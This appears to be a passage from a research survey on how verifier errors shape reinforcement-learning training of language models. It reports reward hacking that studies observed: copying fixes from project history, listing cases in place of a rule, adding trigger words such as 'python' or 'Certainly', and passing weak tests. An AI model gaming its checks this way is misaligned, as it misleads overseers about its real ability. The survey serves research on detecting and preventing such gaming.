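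The paired test can't detect this kind of exposure. It holds the response fixed, and a copied patch passes the tests for the same reason as an original one. The verdict may even be correct, if the claim is only that the patch fixes the bug. The claim that fails is that the policy can fix bugs. To test it, an auditor has to run the policy again without access to the answer and compare the pass rates:

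exposure effect = pass rate with access − pass rate without access

Suppose a policy passes 60 of 100 tasks with the full project history and 45 without it. Some of the 15 extra passes may come from copying the fix, but others may come from legitimately using older changes to understand the code. Removing only the changes made after the bug report would separate the two. It would not remove what the policy remembers from earlier training, such as the Django parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

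## Correct answers without the intended rule or reasoning

Even when there is no answer to copy, a policy can guess the right option or list the expected outputs without finding the rule behind them. The verifier works as written when it accepts these answers, just as a proof checker does when it accepts a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem. But it checked only the answers, so people claim too much if they conclude from a correct verdict that the policy found the rule or reasoned correctly.

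### How often a pass comes from a guess

Suppose a policy answers questions with four options. In 20 percent of its attempts it solves the problem, and those attempts pass 95 percent of the time. In the other 80 percent it guesses, and a quarter of the guesses pass. Out of 1,000 attempts, 190 passes come from solutions and 200 from guesses, so a pass means "solved" only about 49 percent of the time:

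P(solved given pass) = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.25) ≈ 0.49

If the question asks for a number instead, and guesses succeed 1 percent of the time, only 8 guesses pass and the figure rises to about 96 percent. The verifier compares answers perfectly in both cases. The result also depends on how hard the questions are for the policy:

| Attempts that solve the problem | P(solved given pass) if 25% of guesses pass | P(solved given pass) if 1% of guesses pass |
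|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 20% | 49% | 96% |
| 50% | 79% | 99% |

If the policy can only guess on a four-option question, about 4 of 16 sampled answers will still pass, and GRPO will reinforce them as strongly as real solutions.

*Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained on multiple-choice questions, lists as a limitation that the model can reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning. The answer options can also help reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), these models scored 12.63 percent higher than other models on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but only 5.29 percent higher when "none of the above" replaced the correct option on some questions. This suggests that part of the lead came from comparing the options.

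### Right answers from weak reasoning

Real rollouts often fall somewhere between a solution and a guess. *FAPO* (2025) used a model judge to check correct rollouts and found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40 percent of them, depending on the model.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) counts a correct solution as a hack if it replaces the step the problem is meant to test with a shortcut such as a numerical search, a guess or a formula recalled from memory. The hack rate rose from 2.2 percent on common mathematics problems to 28.3 percent on olympiad problems and 37.4 percent on HLE, a set of very hard expert-written questions. Among the frontier models tested, hacks made up between 8.2 and 44.1 percent of the answers credited as correct. GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than Kimi K3, at 48.1 percent to 46.9 percent, but with hacks removed Kimi K3 led by 41.7 percent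 to 38.0 percent.

These rates come from a model judge, which agreed with human experts on 75 percent of 300 solutions. The judge found only 61 percent of the hacks that the experts had identified. It flagged 32.4 percent of the solutions, but the experts had called about a third of those clean. On a set where hacks are rare, such false alarms could outnumber the missed hacks and make the rate too high. Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the judge missed hacks, but their figures don't support this.

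Some of the hacks are also debatable. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues object that this bypasses the intended number theory. But every whole number above 1 has only one factorization into primes, so finding six primes with the right product proves the answer. The pass overstates the model's ability only if it is taken as evidence that the model knows the intended method.

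Undeserved passes don't necessarily ruin training either. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that GRPO favors correct reasoning on average if correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. Let α and β be those two success rates, μ the overall pass rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group:

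average advantage of correct reasoning = (α − μ) / σ

average advantage of incorrect reasoning = (β − μ) / σ

Since μ lies between α and β, the first is positive and the second negative. In the four-option example, α is 0.95, β is 0.25 and μ is 0.39, so the two values are 1.15 and −0.29. So even when half the passes are guesses, training pushes the policy toward solving problems and away from guessing.

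Wen and colleagues also used a model to judge the reasoning behind correct answers. When a problem counted as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, a Qwen model trained with verifiable rewards solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

However, the theorem is about averages and treats all incorrect reasoning as one class. In the same example, a particular shortcut that passed every time would get an advantage of 1.25, which is more than real solutions get on average. *FAPO* gives some reason to worry about this, because the share of correct rollouts with flawed reasoning stayed near 30 percent as accuracy rose. That result comes from a simulation that used accuracy on each problem as a stand-in for the stage of training.

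### Listing the cases instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortcut of this kind. Each task describes some trains and their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the same trains and compares the resulting directions with the correct ones.

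The instructions asked for the pattern in the trains' attributes, but a model can pass without a rule by listing every eastbound train individually, starting with "train0 goes east." The list gives the right labels but can't predict where a new train will go. Some answers had the form of a rule but contained the same list, for example by stating that a train goes east if it has one of several individually named cars. The table of 16 stored queries that passed a coding task's tests was the same type of shortcut.

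To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car but keep the colors and other attributes, then apply the model's original answer to the renamed task. The red-car rule still gives the right labels, but the list fails because it uses the old names. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. The test needs only the model's output, so it also works on closed models.

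They gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 of them in the hardest tier. Adding the real rules to the shortcuts gives the score that a verifier checking only labels would report:

| Model | Hard tasks solved with a real rule | Hard tasks passed by a shortcut | Hard tasks passed on labels alone | Shortcuts on all 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 68% | 83 |
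| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 30% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 77% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 5% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0 |

If only the labels were scored, GPT-5 nano would rank first on the hard tasks, although it found a real rule for only 3 percent of them. Giving GPT-5 mini more effort increased both its real solutions and its shortcuts.

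Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. None of the models they class as trained without such rewards used it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. But the 7 and 32 billion parameter Olmo 3 models, which were trained with verifiable rewards, didn't use it either, and the training methods of the OpenAI models are only presumed. Comparing Olmo 3 32B with Olmo 3.1 is more informative, because Olmo 3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and produced 13 shortcuts, while Olmo 3 32B produced none.

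The best evidence on the cause comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each. One copy's verifier checked labels on the original trains, and the other's checked them on the renamed trains. With the first verifier, the model's rewards on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The original-task reward then kept rising while the renamed-task reward leveled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the second verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This was one run per verifier on one type of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the reward.

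Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A rule that described each eastbound train by its complete set of cars would still pass after renaming, but it would fail on a new train. Testing the rule on trains the model hasn't seen would catch this problem too.

### Whether the reasoning matters to the answer

People tend to assume that the reasoning a policy writes before its answer explains that answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) test this assumption with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

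Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the reasoning changes the policy's own answer. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and calculate how likely the policy would be to give its eventual answer at that point. If the reasoning has T tokens and pₖ is this probability after k of them, then

CIR = (1/T) Σ D(pₖ, p_T)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the answer's probability stays the same throughout the reasoning, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

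Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning leads another reader to a definite answer. Yu and colleagues delete every mention of the answer from the reasoning, then ask a second model to follow what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, since a complete argument shouldn't need the question. Two replies of "no answer found" would also match, so an auditor who reuses the measure should score them as 0. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid.

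Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, so the answer was nearly settled before the model wrote any reasoning. In another run, a Llama model's reasoning on a number puzzle shrank to the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt's format instructions.

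They then trained the Qwen model to answer the same tasks directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average, so the written reasoning had not improved accuracy. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the model trained with reasoning was 18 points more accurate.

The decline isn't universal. On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. SR also generally improved on the puzzles for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reasoning seems most likely to stop contributing to the answer when a model can learn the task without it.

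Rewarding only final answers may be adequate when only the answers matter. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) supports this for school word problems. Training on final answers produced about as few wrong answers as training on feedback about each step, and it required less labeling. Getting correct steps, however, required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback. The paper's methods cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0 percent to 3.4 percent.

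Checking only the answers is reasonable for a tool whose users never read the working and only bring problems like those in training. It isn't enough for tutoring or safety monitoring, which depend on the reasoning. Feedback on steps can also improve the answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found it clearly better than either form of answer-based supervision on MATH, but warned that the dataset may exaggerate the harm from right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

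Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had both been near zero and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 and less than 0.1 without any examples. With the larger sets of examples, accuracy finished between roughly 50 and 63 percent, up from about 30 percent.

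The second remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. Because a policy could raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, Yu and colleagues removed any paraphrase of the question and rescored the reasoning. The gains remained. This remedy needs no expert examples, but it puts direct pressure on the written reasoning, which OpenAI's policy against grading reasoning is meant to prevent.

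Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, score reasoning by how often it leads to a correct answer. They cut each rollout off after 90 percent of its reasoning, have the policy finish it eight times, and use the average result as the reward. This lowers the reward for a lucky guess at the end and gives some reward to a sound argument with a slip in the last line. On short, correct rollouts for hard mathematics problems, only 74 percent of the new endings were correct, even though the verifier was nearly perfect.

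Training on this reward raised a Nemotron model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME to 95.4 percent, compared with 91.5 percent for ordinary GRPO. A Qwen model reached 90.0 percent, compared with 89.0. Qian and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint using the same test scores they report, so all of these figures may be a little high. The method roughly doubles the computation for rollouts. A shortcut that works every time still earns full reward, because the reward is an average over answers.

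### An exact check on stated reasons

Researchers can measure whether a verifier rewards the right reasons only if they know what those reasons are. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses access rules, which decide whether software may carry out an action. The rules depend on ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether a message contains credentials. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so a program can try every one.

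For each decision, the program lists the minimal sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and it is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. For example, if a rule blocks every email that sends credentials to a public site, one minimal sufficient reason for blocking such an email is that the tool is email, the content includes credentials and the destination is a public site.

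The policy receives the rules, the case and the decision, and explains the decision in a few sentences. The exact reward combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The reward also deducts points if the explanation is too long or states the wrong decision.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and with weaker versions of it, and scored every rollout with the exact verifier. Before this training, the model's exact score was 0.731 on rules held out from training. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

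| Verifier used in training | Training reward at the end | Exact score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Do the cited features guarantee the decision? | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision stated | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Model judge picks out the cited features | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors in the cited features | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
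| Exact, with 30% random errors | 0.456 | 0.641 |

The second and third verifiers reward an explanation for including the real causes and deduct nothing for irrelevant ones, so the policy learned to cite extra features. With the second verifier, the average number of cited features rose from between 5 and 6 to about 8. One explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered, and scored 1.00 with this verifier but 0.55 with the exact one. The explanations didn't get longer, so a length check would not have detected the change.

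Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if it scores explanations above their exact value on average, and pessimistic if it scores them below. They also measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it picks the worse of two explanations. The verifier that checks only the stated decision had a selection error of 50 percent, the same as chance. The damage from training grew with the selection error and with the share of training steps that provided a learning signal. When the product of these two was the same, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones.

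The direction of this result is better supported than its size. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but the 95 percent interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. Training on the second verifier in the table lowered the exact score in all ten repeat runs, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average drop of 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the smaller drops, but none accounted for them.

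They recommend erring on the side of pessimism, but pessimism isn't enough by itself. The verifiers with 15 and 30 percent random errors were pessimistic, and the policy's exact scores were as low with them as with the optimistic verifiers. The practical difference is that training reward was visibly poor with these pessimistic verifiers, whereas the optimistic ones gave near-perfect scores as the explanations got worse.

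The result for the decision-only verifier depends partly on the setup. The prompt already contained the decision, so almost every rollout stated it correctly, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal. A policy that had to work out the decision would have had more to learn from this verifier.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the verifier has to decide what evidence a claim needs before it looks for any. Language models break an agent's finished work into claims and list the conditions each claim depends on. They assign each condition a minimum basis, which is either the record of the run or the files and programs the agent delivered. The record is enough to check that "the agent ran the tests", but the verifier has to check the delivered program to establish that "the program passes the tests". Evidence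 from the record can neither confirm nor refute a condition that requires checking the delivered work.

The agent can't weaken the conditions for the final result, because the model that writes them sees only the task and a description of the starting state. Other models then propose checks, run them and review the evidence. Ordinary code works out the verdict:

| Verdict on the final result | When it applies |
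|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds by a conclusive check, at least one of them on the delivered work |
| Supported | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | Everything that the verifier could check holds, but it couldn't check some conditions |
| Unverified | A check failed to finish or its evidence was inadmissible, or all the evidence comes from the record |
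| Refuted | A conclusive check contradicts a required condition |

The output is a certificate that contains the claims, conditions, evidence and verdict, so someone who doubts the verdict can rerun the checks.

Sun and colleagues used the certificates to choose the best of five runs on Terminal-Bench tasks. On the 36 tasks with both passing and failing runs, the method succeeded on 30, compared with 24 for a verifier that scored transcripts with the same language model. Part of this gap may come from the scoring rule, which counts a tie for first place as a success if any tied run passes. The certificates allow only a handful of verdicts, so their results will tie more often than the verifier's fine-grained scores.

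One certificate showed that an incorrect program had passed a benchmark's tests. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and a matching eigenvector (a vector that the matrix only scales, by a factor equal to the eigenvalue). The correctness tests used the same random matrix of each size every time, and the speed test ran 100 more per size without checking the results. The verifier tested 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's output broke the condition stated in the task. That matrix's largest entries were about −5.4 × 10²³, and rounding had erased a small but necessary difference.

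Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. It could also be a bug in an honest attempt, although the agent's own stress test had shown a similar failure and the faulty code stayed in the final version.

The protection depends on a model setting the right conditions and the right minimum for each. Another task asked for the fifth most similar document to a query. The system using GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the agent's own recorded ranking as evidence and marked a wrong answer as verified. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it gave only a partial verdict. But both models verified a repaired database by comparing it with the agent's own repair, and both rejected a working video program because it imported a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed.

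A certificate takes tens of minutes per run, while the agent does the work in about three minutes. That is fast enough for an oracle that audits a few hundred rollouts, but too slow for a training reward.

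## What training does with verifier errors

Any verifier fast enough to supply a training reward will make some mistakes. How much they matter depends on how the training algorithm uses them. A single group of rollouts can illustrate the basic problem.

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for one prompt, and two are correct. The verifier accepts both of those and one wrong rollout. Three of the eight rewards are therefore 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about 1.29, and each rejected one gets about −0.77. The table compares this with a perfect verifier and with one that rejects a correct rollout instead.

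| Rollout | Perfect verifier | One false positive | One false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 1.73 | 1.29 | 2.65 |
| Correct but rejected | none | none | −0.38 |
| Wrong but accepted | none | 1.29 | none |
| Wrong and rejected | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

The false positive gets the same advantage as the two correct rollouts, so a third of the group's positive advantage goes to a wrong response. With the false negative, the update makes one correct response less probable, but it reinforces the other correct response more strongly and doesn't reward any wrong response.

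One such update changes little. The damage builds up when errors keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

### Random errors

Suppose the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, and otherwise on chance. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. A correct response then earns the reward with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a. The difference is

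J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

GRPO subtracts the same mean from every reward in a group and divides by the same standard deviation, σ. The mean cancels when we compare correct and wrong responses, so in a large group

average advantage of correct responses − average advantage of wrong ones = J/σ

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to model training. If p is the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly and η is the learning rate, their simplest model gives

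rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear.
- If J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and training has no systematic effect.
- If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and they take over.

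As long as J is positive, the model predicts that noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. It also predicts that a policy that never solves a prompt will never learn to, because there is no correct response to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on its first attempt.

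| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the model predicts it will. But all the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

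The two runs with J = 0.3 also ended at different scores. The standard deviation, σ, explains this better than Rad and colleagues' convergence rates. They say the result fits those rates, but the rates imply the opposite, that learning is eventually faster without false negatives. When most responses are wrong, a high false-positive rate means many of them are rewarded, which raises σ and shrinks the gap. If every prompt started at 12.8 percent accuracy, the expected gap in their groups of eight would be about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives.

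If training also penalizes drift from the starting policy, the model predicts that final accuracy depends on J, so random errors can lower that accuracy as well as delay reaching it.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The argument for J fails when errors depend on something the policy can change. In May 2026, Egashira and colleagues tested this with sums like the one whose answer is 79.637. They used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 sums per step and four rollouts per sum. A program can compute every answer exactly, so they had a perfect oracle and could add one error at a time to it. They then tested the trained policies on 500 new sums.

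| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B correct | OLMo3-7B correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10 percent of the reference | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
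| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate started near 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the sums. But when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, OLMo was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training.

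Accepting approximate answers led to a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer as well as the right ones. Nearly all the rewards in a group were then equal, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. Rewarding the word "Certainly" also led to a plateau, because the policy could add it to an otherwise ordinary solution.

Rewarding the word "python" caused a collapse. As in the earlier example, responses replaced the arithmetic with code and an invented output. For OLMo, the false-positive rate was very low at the start, so J was close to 1, yet this verifier did far more damage than one that accepted half of all wrong answers at random. Once nearly every response contained the word, the verifier accepted right and wrong answers alike, and J had fallen to about zero. Measuring J before training does not reveal this risk.

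The results also depend on the model being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. When the verifier instead accepted approximate answers, the same model collapsed at most of the tolerances tested, while the base models only plateaued.

Making the error less reliable helped. When the verifier wrongly passed "python" only 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50 percent, the policy stopped exploiting the word, presumably because a correct answer was now much more likely to earn the reward.

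Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with the oracle on some steps. Doing this once every ten steps mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using the oracle on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Which triggers do damage

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues measured two things before training: how often a trigger appeared, and whether it tended to appear in correct responses. They called the second measure the conditional advantage:

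C(t) = average oracle advantage of the responses that contain trigger t

In a group with two correct and two wrong rollouts, the oracle advantage is 1 for each correct rollout and −1 for each wrong one. C is 1 if the trigger appears only in the correct rollouts, and 0 if it appears in one correct and one wrong rollout.

They chose phrases of three tokens that appeared in 5 to 15 percent of OLMo's responses and trained about 60 copies of the model, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

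| Phrase | Initial frequency | C | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers led to collapse. With "reason step by", the policy repeated the prompt's instructions instead of answering. A rarer phrase with the same association did almost no harm, because the policy learned to solve the sums first and stopped using the phrase. Phrases associated with correct answers led to plateaus even when they were fairly rare. As the policy improved, it used them more often, until the verifier was accepting the policy's mistakes too.

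The model by Rad and colleagues may explain why frequency matters. In their equations, when training rewards several kinds of response equally, the one that starts out most common displaces the others. A false positive that starts out almost as common as correct answers therefore has a much better chance of displacing them than a rare one does. Egashira and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

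The four examples don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's frequency multiplied by its conditional advantage. "Let me verify" has a negative product and did almost no harm, but of the triggers with the next higher and next lower products, one went with a collapse and the other with a plateau. It is safer to treat frequency and association as separate warnings. Even the rarer phrases appeared in about one response in twenty, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that a policy almost never produces.

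A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers can still produce less accurate policies. Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier that accepted approximate answers so that it tolerated errors in only one direction. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

For example, suppose the correct answer is 80 and the verifier accepts anything from 72 to 88. A policy that can only estimate the answer is most likely to pass if it aims for 80, the middle of that range. If the verifier accepts only 80 to 88, the safest target is 84. The narrower range rewards fewer wrong answers, but it also teaches the policy to overestimate.

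### Why studies disagree about noise

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a reassuring result with Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. In their main experiment, they inverted all the test results for a group of rollouts with probability q, and drew again each time the prompt came up. Inverting every result reverses every advantage in the group, so apart from a small format penalty,

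average noisy advantage = (1 − 2q) × clean advantage

At q = 0.2, 60 percent of the signal remains on average. The policy's score stayed within 1 point of the clean result at noise rates up to 20 percent and fell by 2 points at 30 percent. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95 percent interval at 20 percent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say they haven't established a safe threshold.

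Their other experiments are less encouraging. Inverting the results of a random 10 percent of rollouts, instead of 10 percent of whole groups, lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4. When a small language model predicted the test results, the score peaked at 70.4 and later fell while the reward from that model rose.

Zhu and Kang found larger accuracy losses with wrong references. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on their cleaned dataset, in which every reference was a wrong answer the same model had given earlier. Compared with training on correct references, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on the standard MATH-500 test and 10.0 points lower on AIME problems. As the share of wrong references rose from 10 to 100 percent, the average loss grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points. The model earned more than twice as much reward on the wrong references as on the correct ones, because it was already likely to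 give those answers.

Ordinary human errors in BIRD, a set of database questions, had a similar effect. Five models trained on the original 600 examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang also tried Cai and colleagues' correction for noisy rewards, but it didn't consistently help, even when they gave it the true error rates.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors of a test suite that people use for training. Zhang trained two sets of policies on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One set earned its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 newer tests per task. Everything else was the same. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, including a 1.5-point margin for an acceptable loss.

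After 400 steps, the policies trained on the original tests had earned 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 held-out tasks, scored with the newer kind of tests, they were only 0.20 points worse. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, well inside the margin. The share of rewards going to false positives didn't grow in these runs or in 800-step runs with two other models. For one of those two, a Llama model, the check would probably have missed a rise of four points.

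Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main model and found real bugs in 47.6 percent. Most of the rest came from problems with the newer tests, such as invalid inputs. In about 12 percent of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so only programs that the newer tests rejected received positive advantage.

The difference is small partly because of the setup. The newer tests also made mistakes, so Zhang compared two imperfect verifiers. The policies also improved by only about 2 points on the held-out tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of that gain.

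| Study | Error | Same error every time? | Do correct responses still pass? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Inverted results for whole groups | No | Usually | About 2 points lost at 30% noise |
| Zhu and Kang | Wrong references | Yes | No | About 9 points lost when all are wrong |
| Zhang | Too few tests | Yes | Yes | 0.20 points lost |
| Egashira and colleagues | "python" accepted | Yes | Yes | Almost all accuracy lost |

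Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate the types of error. Their argument explains the first two rows well. The errors in Plesner and colleagues' study change from one encounter to the next and partly cancel out, while an incorrect reference answer rewards the same mistake every time.

Zhang's mild result is better explained by how the verifier treats correct responses than by the persistence of its errors. A weak test suite still accepts correct programs, so J for that task is rarely below zero, whereas a wrong reference rejects every correct answer and accepts a wrong one, which makes J negative for that question. Persistence can't explain the mild result, because a weak test suite also accepts the same wrong program every time.

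The "python" verifier also accepted correct answers, so it must differ from Zhang's tests in some other way. The likely difference is that one habit was enough to pass on every sum, while the false positives in Zhang's experiment were concentrated on particular tasks. They made up 45.9 percent of rewards on tasks with known gaps and 2.1 percent on the others. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so training had no single program to reinforce. Untrained models also made most of the same mistakes, which suggests that the tests were selecting errors the models already made, not teaching new ones.

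Gupta and Joshi classify Zhang's false positives as errors that the policy can't exploit. Nobody could have been sure of this before training, so the classification describes the outcome without explaining it. A larger model might find a habit that passes many weak test suites, such as handling only the examples in the prompt.

Error type doesn't explain every difference either. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with rewards inverted for 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 percent inverted, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Restoring the usual limit on the size of each update recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of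 the loss may have come from the training setup.

### Why a rising score doesn't validate a verifier

Benchmark gains after training are not enough to show that a verifier is accurate, because a policy can also improve when trained with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has J = 0, so it provides no information about which answers are right.

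The gains were much smaller or negative for Llama and OLMo2 models, and they largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- The limit on update size may favor behavior that was already common. For this model, that includes reasoning in a code-like style, which tends to help it.
- The model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8 percent.
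- Stronger models may benefit from almost any training of this kind. Researchers have since found gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family.

These explanations are still disputed, but in all of them the improvement comes from something other than the verifier's judgment. Zhu and Kang's results also suggest this. Rewarding the model just for putting an answer in a box worked at least as well as training it on entirely wrong references, and both raised its first-attempt accuracy.

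Random references differ from random rewards. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as the reference answers, accuracy ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. J was close to zero in both cases, so J alone does not predict whether accuracy will rise or fall.

A benchmark gain is therefore evidence about a verifier only when compared with the gain from another reward. If a policy gains 20 points with the real verifier and 18 with a random reward, only about 2 points can be attributed to the verifier. Even then, if the benchmark uses the same faulty scoring rule, the policy's false positives would raise its score.

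### Effects beyond the training task

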